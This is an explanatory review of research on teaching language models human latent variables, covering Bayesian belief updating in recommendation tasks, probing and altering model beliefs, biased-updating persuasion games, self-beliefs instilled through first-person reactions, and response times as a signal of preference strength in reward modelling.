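The models had trained only on flights, but they also improved at recommending hotels and products from an online shop. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations by Gemma after five rounds.

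| Task | Not fine-tuned | Trained on true choices | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37 | 61 | 76 | 81 (Bayesian Assistant) |
| Hotels | 37 | 53 | 66 | 81 (Bayesian Assistant) |
| Web shopping | 54 | 61 | 73 | 84 (trained directly on shopping) |

The shopping task is the most interesting because it would be hard to write a Bayesian Assistant for it. The simulated shoppers wanted things like a machine-washable shirt or a bed with drawers, and there are too many possible wishes to list and weigh. The result suggests that developers could build a model of belief for a simple task and have some of the skill carry over to a messier one. The advantage over training on true choices was smaller in the shopping task, and for Qwen (69% against 66%) it was not statistically significant. In all these tasks, the model picks one of three options and then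 learns which was right, so the results don't show that the skill would help a model infer, say, an illness from symptoms.

To test the models on real customers, Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose from five sets of flights. People's choices matched their stated preferences only about 60% of the time, and both the Bayesian Assistant and the fine-tuned models did much worse than they had with simulated customers. The fine-tuned models still improved from round to round, and those trained on the Bayesian Assistant continued to do better than those trained on true choices. Models without fine-tuning did not improve, but they did well from the start because most people want cheap flights, which a model can assume without learning about the individual. As a result, models trained on the Bayesian Assistant clearly outperformed those without fine-tuning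 in only some model families.

With these human customers, the models trained on the Bayesian Assistant also did better than the Bayesian Assistant itself. Its formula gives a probability of zero to any preference that conflicts with even one choice. If someone who wants cheap flights picks an expensive one by mistake, the assistant rules out their true preference, and no later evidence can change that. Gemma had learned a version of the rule that was more tolerant of mistakes. In simulations, it did better than the Bayesian Assistant when customers made the wrong choice between 10% and 60% of the time. Training on an assistant that allowed for mistakes might have produced an even better model.

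### Looking for the belief inside the model

A model could make good recommendations without first working out what the customer wants. van Steenkiste and Linzen, who also worked on the original paper, take its results to suggest that language models can internalise the core principles of Bayesian inference. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, tested this by examining the internal activity of the same models. They set four requirements and reached these verdicts:

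| Requirement | Not fine-tuned | Trained on true choices | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends what Bayes' rule implies | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Represents the beliefs that Bayes' rule implies | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Uses those beliefs when it recommends | Fail | Fail | Partial pass |
| Turns those beliefs into a choice in the right way | Fail | Fail | Partial pass |

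Most of the analysis is of Gemma. The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant (the Bayes-trained model) made the same recommendation as the assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on the oracle's true choices. When the Bayes-trained model disagreed with the assistant, it also stayed closer to the assistant's ranking. In those cases, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second-ranked flight and 17% to its last-ranked flight. The oracle-trained model gave them 48% and 26% when it disagreed.

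To test whether the models represented beliefs, the researchers used probes, which are small classifiers, to try to read the Bayesian Assistant's belief about each of the customer's four preferences from the models' internal activity. The best probes had an average error of 0.25 for the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 for the oracle-trained one, on a scale where zero is perfect and treating every preference as equally likely scores about 0.66. Probes did little better than 0.66 on Gemma without fine-tuning. So the oracle-trained model had also formed a rough version of the latent variable, what customers wanted, although it was trained only on outcomes and its training data never mentioned preferences.

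A probe can find information that the model never uses. In these models, the accuracy of the belief a probe read out did not predict how closely the model's choice probabilities matched the Bayesian Assistant's.

### Changing the belief to see whether the choice changes

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore altered the beliefs directly. To make a model "believe" that a customer liked long flights, they took the 500 training conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant was most confident of this and averaged the model's internal activity across them. They then mixed this average in equal parts with the model's activity during a new conversation, starting after the customer's feedback on the fourth round. If the model uses its belief about duration, its next recommendation should shift towards longer flights.

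When the researchers changed the Bayesian Assistant's belief in the same way, its recommendation changed in roughly a third of the conversations. They used these results as the standard for the language models. They scored each model separately on the conversations where the recommendation should change and those where it should not, then averaged the two scores. A model that never changes its recommendation gets 0.5. The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the oracle-trained model 0.52. Mixing in random activity of the same strength had almost no effect.

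This is much better evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the Bayes-trained model's choices depend on something that works like a belief about the customer. It has several weaknesses:

- The researchers chose which parts of the network to alter by finding what worked in the Bayes-trained model. The oracle-trained model might keep a usable belief somewhere else.
- They had to alter 33 word fragments across eight layers, since changing a single point did nothing. An average over so much activity might carry other things that the 500 conversations had in common, such as the kinds of flights on offer.
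- The test barely worked on Qwen, even after Bayesian training had raised its accuracy from 37% to 68%. Either Qwen improved without using beliefs of this kind, or the method can't find them in every model.

Next, the researchers swapped the two models' beliefs. The Bayes-trained model's beliefs raised the oracle-trained model's score from 0.52 to 0.61, and the oracle-trained model's beliefs lowered the Bayes-trained model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. If the models differed only in the quality of their beliefs, the oracle-trained model should have scored close to 0.77 after the swap. They probably also differ in how they turn beliefs into choices, though the swap might also lose some information if the networks encode beliefs a little differently.

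Another test supports the first of these explanations. The researchers read each model's beliefs with probes and put them into the Bayesian Assistant's formula for choosing a flight. With the oracle-trained model's beliefs, the formula chose the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant 78% of the time, 9 percentage points more often than the model itself did. With the Bayes-trained model's beliefs, it did so 86% of the time, a gain of only 2 points. The oracle-trained model evidently had useful information about customers that it did not use in its recommendations, while the Bayes-trained model did about as well as its beliefs allowed. Llama showed the same pattern, with gains of 10 and 3 points, but Qwen did not, with gains of 6 and 7.

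The Bayes-trained model doesn't seem to reason in the same steps as its teacher, the Bayesian Assistant, which revises its belief after every round. When the researchers blocked connections so that each recommendation could draw only on the latest feedback and whatever the model had carried forward, its agreement with the teacher fell from 84% to 56%. When they let it gather all the evidence at the end, agreement fell only to 68%. The model apparently relies more on looking back over the whole conversation than on keeping a running belief, although neither description fits it well.

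### How far this is from training on human beliefs

These two studies are fairly good evidence that a language model can learn a variable from the output of a model of belief and then use it. But they differ from the dark-matter proposal in three important ways.

Qiu and colleagues wrote the simulated customers' preferences, so they didn't have to infer them. They also wrote the rule that turned preferences into choices, so the Bayesian Assistant's account of how customers choose was essentially correct. Cognitive models of real people are not guaranteed to be correct, and the values that psychologists fit often change from one task to the next. With the 500 real customers, the Bayesian Assistant's account was only roughly right, and its accuracy fell sharply.

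The teacher was also an ideal reasoner, and no part of it was fitted to people, because Qiu and colleagues want AI assistants to reason better than people do. A model that faithfully copied the 720 people who played the assistant would presumably have ended up near their 47%. The experiment therefore supports training on good reasoning, but leaves open whether a model would gain anything from human beliefs, including their errors.

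Qiu and colleagues trained the models only on the Bayesian Assistant's choices, except in a supplementary test where they trained Gemma on the assistant's beliefs. They tested each version in two ways. In one, it recommended flights itself. In the other, they asked it what the customer preferred and put its answers into the Bayesian Assistant's formula.

| Gemma trained on | Accuracy of its own recommendations | Accuracy using its stated beliefs |
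|---|---|---|
| The Bayesian Assistant's choices | 76% | 72% |
| Its most probable account of the customer's preferences | 55% | 79% |
| Both | 78% | 79% |

The version trained only on beliefs learned to state them very well but made limited use of them in its recommendations. This weakness is expected when a latent variable is used as an extra prediction target. Training on beliefs and choices together avoided the problem but gained only two points over training on choices alone, so in this task beliefs added little once the model had seen good choices.

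### Rewarding a stated belief

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, used models of biased reasoning and rewarded the stated belief itself. They built a persuasion game from criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A prosecutor presents the evidence in three rounds, and a language model playing the court judges how likely it is that the defendant is guilty.

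One of their cognitive models, developed by the economist David Grether, adds two exponents to Bayes' rule:

new odds of guilt = (old odds)^a × (strength of the evidence)^b

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. When a and b are both 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose the court starts with a 20% chance of guilt, or odds of 1 to 4, and hears evidence with a strength of 4. A Bayesian court moves to even odds, or 50%. A court with b = 0.5 underreacts to the evidence and moves only to 33%. A court with a = 0.5 gives too little weight to its starting belief and moves to 67%. In another of their models, the court's belief ends up partway between the Bayesian answer and some fixed belief, such as the one it started with.

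Large models such as GPT-5 could roughly follow these rules when a prompt described them, but small models could not reliably. The researchers therefore trained three small models with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 minus the gap between the model's probability of guilt and the rule's, so a model that answered 50% when the rule gave 67% would receive 0.83.

Training reduced the average gap by 26.5% on biases more extreme than those in the training data. The gaps fell from 24–28 percentage points to 17–23, which is still a large error for a probability. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models only on Grether's rule. The skill carried over best to ordinary Bayesian updating and worst to motivated updating, in which people balance accuracy against staying close to their existing beliefs.

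The target is also less reliable than the equation makes it look, because a rule needs a number for the strength of each piece of evidence, and these numbers came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Crowdworkers largely agreed with its ratings, but the calculation doesn't use any juror's actual belief. The reward also applies only to the probability of guilt that the model reports, and Gemma's results with flights show that a model's decisions need not follow the beliefs it has learned to state.

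Cheng and colleagues did fit Grether's rule to real decisions in one analysis. They estimated a and b for each of 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases, and put the values into prompts. With these prompts, the stronger models matched the historical verdicts roughly 5% to 9% better than when they were asked to play a judge. The improvement may partly reflect how often each court convicted, which the fitted values could capture without describing how anyone weighed evidence. Juries decided the verdicts, although the researchers attribute them to the judge, and sessions averaged 127 cases. The values therefore describe a pattern of verdicts by many people, not one person's way of thinking. The researchers used these values only in prompts. For training, they picked biases from a range, so they never trained a model on values fitted to people.

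The simulated courts were still useful. Small models that practised persuading a mixture of biased and unbiased courts later shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than models that practised only on Bayesian ones, including when persuading GPT-5-mini. The biases had to be varied for this purpose, but they didn't have to match any real person's. More persuasive AI may not be desirable, though, and the paper warns about covert manipulation.

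### Learning a belief from passing reactions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* that a model can pick up a belief without a formula or explicit target for it, if all its training text comes from the same state of mind. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, which holds that a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate thoughts, how they cope, what they notice and remember, and how they explain events.

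The researchers trained ten open models, with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. They trained each version of a model on reactions written from only one of six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, worthy, unlovable, lovable, incapable or capable. The reactions rarely mentioned the belief. They then gave the models 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief, and recorded which reply the model gave the highest probability.

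The models were trained only on immediate thoughts, but their choices also changed on five other kinds of response, including coping, memory and explanations of events. On these, they chose the reply that matched the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from an average of 17%. The increase was between 14 and 24 percentage points in all ten models. Among replies with the same positive or negative tone as the training, about half matched the exact belief. If the training had only shifted the models' general mood, a third would have matched, so mood could explain only part of the increase. The belief of being unlovable was an exception. Training on it increased "worthless" replies more than "unlovable" ones.

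The belief also affected behaviour unrelated to the training text. Wu and colleagues predicted that models trained to react as incapable people would give up more easily on factual questions, then tested this by adding "I don't know" as an option to a multiple-choice test. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" version was about three to six times as likely to choose that option as the "capable" one. The two versions had about the same knowledge, since they scored almost equally well without the extra option, and "I don't know" appeared in only four of the 343 reactions used to train the "incapable" version. Developers commonly train assistants and companion characters on first-person examples of how the character talks, so they may already be instilling such beliefs by accident.

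The researchers also found part of the belief inside the models. They measured how training changed a model's internal activity on questions about immediate thoughts, then added that change to a copy without that training. This reproduced 30% to 60% of the shift on the other kinds of response.

Training on outcomes alone can therefore teach a model a hidden variable. It probably worked here because the models had already learned how people with these beliefs behave. In 14 of 16 cases, describing the belief in a prompt was enough to produce the same effects on behaviour. Training may mainly have selected a type of character that is common in ordinary text. That would not work for mental processes that ordinary text barely records, which are the ones the dark-matter proposal is about. The effect was also less specific when the training text mixed reactions from different beliefs, and most training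 data mixes the beliefs of millions of people.

GPT-4o wrote all the reactions to fit each belief, so the study shows how a theory of human belief can affect a model, but not whether the theory's categories describe people well. The evidence for the categories is mixed. Nine clinicians matched the test replies to the intended belief 80% of the time. Among 515 adults who took a shorter version of the test, those who chose more negative replies had lower self-esteem and more symptoms of depression. But people who chose "incapable" replies for one kind of response were hardly more likely to choose "incapable" replies for another kind than "worthless" or "unlovable" ones. The test measures general negativity fairly well but barely distinguishes the three negative beliefs, at least in people who are not patients. The trained models separated these beliefs more clearly than the 515 adults did.

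The models' beliefs were also less responsive to events than a person's would be. Training made some replies more probable even when the prompt was just "Say something." After the researchers subtracted this general effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the shift fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. The belief of being incapable also did not show up more in situations about achievement than in those about relationships.

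## Inferring strength of preference from response times

Developers already train chatbots on people's preferences between answers, so strength of preference may be the easiest latent cognitive variable for them to add. Raters would not have to do anything new, because the web page that records which answer they chose can also record how long they took. Psychologists have studied the link between response time and strength of preference for decades, and since 2024 several groups have used it to estimate preferences more accurately. Nearly all the gains so far come from simulated raters or simple laboratory choices, and response times did not help in a test on real feedback about language models' answers.

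### What a choice leaves out

In the usual method, a rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The developer trains a reward model to give each answer a score, so that the scores predict these picks, and then uses the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Scores and picks are normally linked by the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

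probability of choosing A over B = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))]

Here r is an answer's score. This is the slot-machine choice rule with β set to 1, written in terms of the gap between the scores. If A is one point ahead, the rater picks it 73% of the time, and if it is three points ahead, 95% of the time.

A reward model could therefore learn how strong a preference is from how consistently people choose the same answer. But *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes that large datasets typically contain each comparison only once. The label then records only that someone chose A over B, and a model trained on that label alone would fit it best by scoring A infinitely higher than B. In practice, the network gives similar answers similar scores, which keeps the gaps finite, but it estimates strength indirectly from other comparisons.

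Strength of preference matters when a chatbot has to weigh risks. Suppose one way of answering is usually excellent and occasionally disastrous, while another is always mediocre. Choosing between them requires knowing how much people prefer excellent answers to mediocre ones and mediocre answers to disastrous ones, not just that they do. Knowing the strength of preferences can also make some comparisons unnecessary. If a rater strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, they presumably prefer B to C.

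Even thousands of choices between the same two answers aren't enough to determine how strong the preference is. Someone who picks answer A 73% of the time may have a mild preference and choose carefully, or a strong preference and choose carelessly.

### Drift and boundary

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. A running total starts at zero and moves up and down at random, but it also drifts at a rate v, which is the difference in utility between the two options (how much more the person values one than the other). When the total reaches a boundary at b, the person chooses one option, and when it reaches −b, they choose the other. Cautious people have a higher boundary, so they take longer and choose more consistently. The model gives two formulas:

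probability of choosing the better option = 1 / [1 + exp(−2bv)]

mean decision time = (b / v) × tanh(bv)

The function tanh rises from zero and levels off at 1. When v is zero, the mean time is b².

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a gap in scores of 2bv. A reward model trained only on choices therefore learns preference multiplied by caution, and cannot separate them. Response times can, as these two raters show (times are in arbitrary units):

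| Rater | Boundary b | Drift v | Chooses the better option | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a mild preference | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Hasty, with a strong preference | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |

To calculate the preference, we count each choice of the better option as +1 and each choice of the other as −1. The average choice divided by the mean time equals v/b, which is 0.5 for the careful rater and 2 for the hasty one. The choices alone give bv, which is 0.5 for both raters. Multiplying v/b by bv gives v², so v is 0.5 for the careful rater and 1 for the hasty one.

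Times are most useful when preferences are strong. With the boundary fixed at 1, the formulas give:

| Drift v | Chooses the better option | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Raising the drift from 0 to 0.5 changes choices a lot but barely changes response times. When the drift rises from 2 to 4, choices stay almost identical, but the mean response time halves.

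### From repeated questions to single ones

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the ratio of choice to response time to learn preferences faster. Its example is an online shop whose users skip nearly every product. The skips alone hardly distinguish products a user dislikes from those they almost bought, but people tend to be quicker to skip the ones they dislike.

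One method is to ask someone the same question several times, divide their average choice by their average response time, and fit a linear formula that predicts this ratio from the features of the options. If choosing A counts as 1 and choosing B counts as −1, someone who picks A nine times out of ten has an average choice of 0.8. Their estimated strength of preference is 0.4 if they take two seconds on average, and 0.8 if they take one.

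The researchers tested this on a program that selects questions to find a person's favourite option in a limited time. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated that person's answers. On all three datasets, the program made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices. A program that used only choices but concentrated on close calls, where choices are most informative, did worse. People take longer over close calls, and the program can't identify them in advance. Because the drift-diffusion model generated the answers, these results show how much response times could help if the model is right, but they don't test whether it is.

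Repeating questions is impractical in chatbot training. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, therefore replaced the average time over repeated answers with a prediction of the mean time for each pair. Any error in that prediction would normally distort the estimated preference, so they designed a training error that largely cancels it:

error = [choice − (time − t) × r₀ − t × r]²

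Here t is the predicted mean time, r₀ is a rough estimate of the preference from choices alone, and r is the estimate that training adjusts. If t is too high, the actual times fall short of it on average, and the middle term corrects most of the resulting error. Suppose the boundary and the true preference are both 1, r₀ is 0.8, and t is 20% too high. The estimate is then 0.83 without the middle term and 0.97 with it. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in t and r₀, so it is small if both are fairly small.

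For linear scoring formulas, Sawarni and colleagues proved that error grows exponentially with the size of the preferences when a method uses only choices, but only polynomially when it also uses response times. In their simulations, where a random neural network supplied the true preferences, using response times reduced the average squared error by 29% at the lowest boundary they tried and by 50% at the highest. The practical benefit was smaller, with regret (how much worse the model's picks are than the best available ones) falling by 15% and 18% respectively. Regret fell almost as much without the middle term, so that term improved the estimates of preference strength more than it improved the picks.

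Their most realistic test used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of AI-generated images for studying people's preferences. But an existing model called PickScore supplied the "true" preferences, and a simulated drift-diffusion process produced both the choices and the times, so the improvement in that test is not evidence of how long people actually take to compare images.

### Ranking each rater's quick and slow choices

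Kaufmann and colleagues assume only that, when the same person answers similar questions, quicker choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. This is a weaker assumption than the exact drift-diffusion formulas require. Their method, ResponseRank, ranks each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model so that the score gaps between chosen and rejected answers follow the same order, from largest to smallest. It never compares one rater's times with another's, so it doesn't matter that some people read faster.

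An imaginary comparison with a gap of zero goes at the end of each list, which pushes the reward model to score every chosen answer above the rejected one. The probability that a particular comparison comes first is

exp(its gap) / [sum of exp(gap) for all comparisons in the list + 1]

where the 1 comes from the imaginary comparison. The same formula then gives the probability of each later place, with the comparisons already placed left out. If a list contains two real comparisons, with gaps of 1.7 and 0.5, the order with the larger gap first has a probability of 42%, and the reverse order has a probability of 17%. Training therefore favours giving the quicker choice the larger gap. For a list with just one real comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, so developers could mix data with and without response times.

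In simulations with up to 50 training comparisons, ResponseRank matched the ordinary method with 61% to 83% of the data. Accuracy rose more when the simulated times followed preferences fairly closely (from 76.9% to 80.8%) than when they came from a drift-diffusion process (from 76.3% to 77.7%). Single times from such a process are very noisy. With a boundary of 1, the mean time is 1.00 for someone who is indifferent, with a standard deviation of 0.82, and 0.48 for someone with a drift of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the indifferent person will sometimes answer first.

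Some groups of simulated raters were much slower than others. When the researchers sorted everyone's answers by response time in a single list, accuracy in the drift-diffusion simulation fell to 69.9%, which was worse than ignoring response times.

The next test used MultiPref, a dataset with real response times in which 227 crowdworkers compared language models' answers to 5,323 prompts, with four annotations of each pair. Ranking by response time, separately for each rater, performed poorly, and Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that response time was not a useful signal of preference strength in this dataset.

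The ranking method worked with a different signal, so it was not the problem. When the researchers ranked comparisons by how much their four annotations agreed, the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests reward models on unfamiliar data, rose by 3.0 percentage points. The model also matched the ordinary method's score with about 30% fewer comparisons. Ranking by whether raters called their preference "slight" or "clear" added only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

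Agreement differs from strength of preference, though. Four people may all slightly prefer the same answer, just as everyone may be 51% sure that a blurry photograph shows a truck. Agreement can also be measured only where several people rate the same pair, whereas a website could record a response time for every choice.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times failed because MultiPref's raters also had to state the strength of their preference, judge the answers on several qualities and justify their decisions. If so, the recorded time includes much more than the time spent choosing. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a dataset collected with a simpler procedure.

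### The average preference of people who disagree

Sawarni and colleagues assume that everyone has the same preferences, apart from differences recorded in the model's input. Real raters disagree, and preference datasets often don't record who made each choice. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that no number of choices from such a group is enough to identify its average preference. Adding response times is enough, provided that all the raters share the same boundary.

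Suppose the boundary is 1, and most raters mildly prefer answer A while a minority strongly prefers B:

| Share of raters | Preference for A (v) | Chance of choosing A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 25% | −2 | 2% | 0.48 |

The group's average preference is −0.125, which slightly favours B. But A wins 55% of the choices, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them estimates a preference of 0.11 in favour of A. A developer who saw only the choices could not distinguish this group from one in which everybody mildly preferred A.

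Response times show that preferences differ within this group. The average response time is 0.68 for people who choose B and 0.92 for people who choose A. If everyone had the same preference, the two averages would be equal, because in the drift-diffusion model a person takes as long, on average, to choose the worse option as to choose the better one.

Echenique and colleagues turn this into an estimate by giving each choice a weight that depends on its response time:

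average preference = average of (choice × weight)

They prove that only one smooth weighting gives the right answer on average for every mix of preferences. With a boundary of 1, their formula gives these weights:

| Response time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

The method has to estimate the boundary too, and does so mainly from the quickest responses. The farther away the boundary is, the rarer very quick responses are. As λ increases, the quantity

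−log[average of exp(−λ × time)] / √(2λ)

approaches b, because a large λ leaves only the quickest responses with any influence. Combining the results for two values of λ makes the estimate more accurate. The method works in principle even if each rater makes just one choice and never returns.

In simulations, the Bradley-Terry model's error levelled off as data accumulated, even though the researchers had given the model the true boundary, while the new method's error kept falling. Ignoring disagreement can lead a method to select a much worse option. Echenique and colleagues cite a result by Gölz and colleagues that, in the worst case, the best option can have several times the average utility of the one a choice-only method selects, even with unlimited data.

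### From payments to pages of text

The human evidence for these estimators comes from much simpler decisions than judging chatbot answers. Echenique and colleagues used an experiment in which people chose between a small payment today and a larger one between a day and a year later. They used up to 5,000 anonymized choices to estimate how 98 participants, on average, traded money against waiting. The estimate, a direction in a two-dimensional space, was about 3.6 degrees from the target with response times and about 6.5 degrees without them.

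That is an improvement, but both estimates were close to the target. The researchers calculated the target by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices and averaging the results, so it was not an independent measure of what people wanted, and it gave more weight to more cautious participants.

Three of the same researchers had already used this experiment to predict individuals' choices in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025). They fitted each person's model to 100 choices and predicted another 40, with an average error rate of 6%. Including response times made the predictions more accurate and made people appear more patient than their choices alone suggested. About 95% of response times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. They present this as a success, but a drift-diffusion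 process with typical settings would put only about 80% of times in that range, so the fitted model probably overestimates how much people's times vary.

Another problem with chatbot answers is that response times include the time raters spend reading. The standard model allows for a fixed delay before evidence begins to build up. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that not knowing this delay made little difference in their simulations, and Sawarni and colleagues proved that a small error in the delay has only a minor effect on their estimate. Echenique and colleagues can estimate a constant delay from the data, but they leave delays that vary between raters or questions for future work.

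With long texts, the delay is large and variable. Suppose a rater reads for 30 seconds, then needs two seconds for a clear preference or four for a weak one. The totals are 32 and 34 seconds, and one extra paragraph could easily hide the difference. Echenique and colleagues suggest that their linear model could handle this with an extra feature that affects the drift. That seems a poor fit, because an extra term in the drift pushes the rater towards one of the answers, while a long text delays the choice whichever answer they prefer. The basic model also assumes a steady drift, but people form opinions as they read, and a factual error in the last paragraph can reverse a preference that had been building up for half a minute.

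Distraction is another problem, which Li, Zhang and colleagues name as a limitation for crowdsourced data. If a rater with a strong preference answers the phone before clicking, the recorded time suggests a weak one. Fast, careless clicks may distort the estimate more. Under the weights that Echenique and colleagues derive, a click after 0.05 units of time counts about 19 times as much as one after 0.5. Careless clicks that favour neither answer would cancel out on average but make the estimate much noisier. They would also lower the estimated boundary, which depends on the fastest responses.

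Raters also differ in caution, which affects the central assumption of that method. Echenique and colleagues prove that if boundaries vary, their basic estimate of the boundary tends towards the lowest one in the group. Suppose hasty raters have a boundary of 0.5 and careful raters have a boundary of 1, so the estimate settles at 0.5. A careful rater's choice after 0.5 units of time should have a weight of 1.0, but it would get 0.008. The result would mostly reflect the preferences of hasty raters. The error is small if boundaries are similar. Developers could also estimate a separate boundary for each type of task or group of raters, but they could not estimate one for each person from a single choice.

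Drift also may not measure how much someone cares. Psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model for tasks in which they could measure the strength of a stimulus objectively, so a high drift originally meant that the stimulus was easy to judge. If one chatbot answer says that 7 × 8 is 54, raters may reject it immediately without caring much about it. They may take a long time to choose between two pieces of medical advice that differ subtly, even if the difference matters a great deal to them. A reward model trained on response times could therefore learn to give the biggest rewards for avoiding obvious faults.

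Drift is also hard to compare between people, because doubling a person's drift, boundary and random noise together leaves their choices and response times unchanged. Setting the noise to 1 for everyone removes this ambiguity, but it means that each person's preference is measured relative to their own noise. An expert who sees the difference between two answers clearly would therefore seem to have a stronger preference than a novice who cares just as much. This matters for the average that Echenique and colleagues want to calculate, which treats a unit of drift as worth the same in everyone.

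Some of these doubts are easy to test. Raters could read both answers before a "choose" button appears, so that response times include less reading time, and give any explanation after choosing. Researchers could then lengthen both answers without changing their quality, which should not change the estimated strength of preference, or make one answer clearly worse, which should increase it. To separate how much raters care from how easy the choice is, researchers could also ask them what they would give up to get the better answer.

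If the estimates passed, developers could use them directly in the reward. But Kaufmann and colleagues evaluated reward models without using them to train a chatbot, and Echenique and colleagues leave that for future work. They also note that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet record response times.

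## Training on spoken thoughts, eye movements and similarity judgements

A response time is a single number for a whole decision. Researchers can also record what people say as they think through a problem, how their eyes move as they read, and which of several pictures they judge most alike. Mineault and colleagues want to train AI on all of these records, provided they contain information that ordinary training data lacks. Similarity judgements have the best experimental support so far, although they contributed only a small part of the practical benefit in the main study. The decisive experiments on spoken thoughts and eye movements have not yet been done.

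### What people can report about their own thinking

In a think-aloud study, people say whatever comes to mind while they work on a problem, and researchers infer their steps from the transcripts. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used such transcripts to develop the General Problem Solver, an early AI program.

The method depends on people being able to report their own thinking. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that they often can't. In one experiment, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their behaviour, they often just offer a plausible theory of why someone would behave that way.

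K. Anders Ericsson and Simon replied in 1980 that the reliability of such reports depends on what researchers ask and when. People can report a thought while they are having it, such as "ten times three is thirty", without disturbing it much. If someone asks them afterwards why they did something, as happened with the shoppers, they may have to guess.

Both views may be right. A transcript could show which stockings a shopper considered, and in what order, without showing that their position influenced the choice. Spoken thoughts are therefore more promising as a record of the steps people take than of the causes of their preferences.

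Thinking aloud might also change how people think. Russo and colleagues found signs of this in 1989, but a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox and colleagues found no evidence that asking people to think aloud changes their behaviour (both cited in Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, 2025).

### Five thousand puzzles solved aloud

Psychologists largely gave up the method because someone had to analyse every transcript by hand, which limited most studies to a few people. Wurgaft and colleagues automated the analysis and ran what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment to date. They asked 640 people to talk while playing the Game of 24, in which players make 24 from four numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Every 20 seconds, software checked whether each player was speaking and prompted anyone who had gone quiet. The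 researchers still discarded almost a quarter of the recordings, mostly because they contained nothing relevant to the puzzle. That left 4,947 recordings from 541 people.

Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned each transcript into a search graph. Each point in the graph is a set of available numbers, and each link is an operation that leads from one set to another. Suppose the numbers are 3, 4, 6 and 10, and a player says: "Ten times three is thirty, minus six is 24, but I still have the four. I need an eight to go with the three. Ten minus six is four, plus four is eight." The graph would contain these steps:

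| Step | Numbers available |
|---|---|
| Start | 3, 4, 6, 10 |
| 10 × 3 = 30 | 4, 6, 30 |
| 30 − 6 = 24 | 4, 24 (dead end) |
| Work back from 24 to a subgoal | 3, 8 |
| Return to the start: 10 − 6 = 4 | 3, 4, 4 |
| 4 + 4 = 8 | 3, 8 |
| 3 × 8 = 24 | 24 (solved) |

The player's final answer contains only the last three operations. The graph also includes the dead end and the subgoal, but it cannot represent vaguer thoughts, such as a hunch that the solution involves multiplication.

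Two of the researchers coded 50 transcripts by hand, which took them a little over eight hours on average. Claude coded the whole collection in less than two hours for $74. Its graphs matched the researchers' somewhat less well than the researchers' matched each other.

Another 60 people played without being told to talk. They solved 53% of their puzzles, compared with 49% for talkers on the same puzzles, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). They were also about seven seconds faster per puzzle. The same puzzles tended to be hard for both groups, so talking probably slows people down without much changing how they search. But the silent group was small, so the experiment could have missed a modest change.

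The transcripts appear to contain information that the answers lack. People solved 20% of the puzzles that required division, compared with 59% of the others. Among those who failed a division puzzle, 47% had never tried division, according to their graphs. The outcome alone doesn't distinguish them from players who tried division and got stuck. Some of them may have thought of division without mentioning it. Researchers could test this by giving everyone a hint to try division. If people who never mentioned division hadn't thought of it, the hint should help them most.

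Other findings depend more on which language model produced the graphs. In Claude's graphs, people who set one subgoal solved 65% of puzzles, compared with 53% for those who set none. Such patterns weakened or lost statistical significance in graphs from two other language models, although those models also made more coding errors.

### Using transcripts to choose a cognitive model

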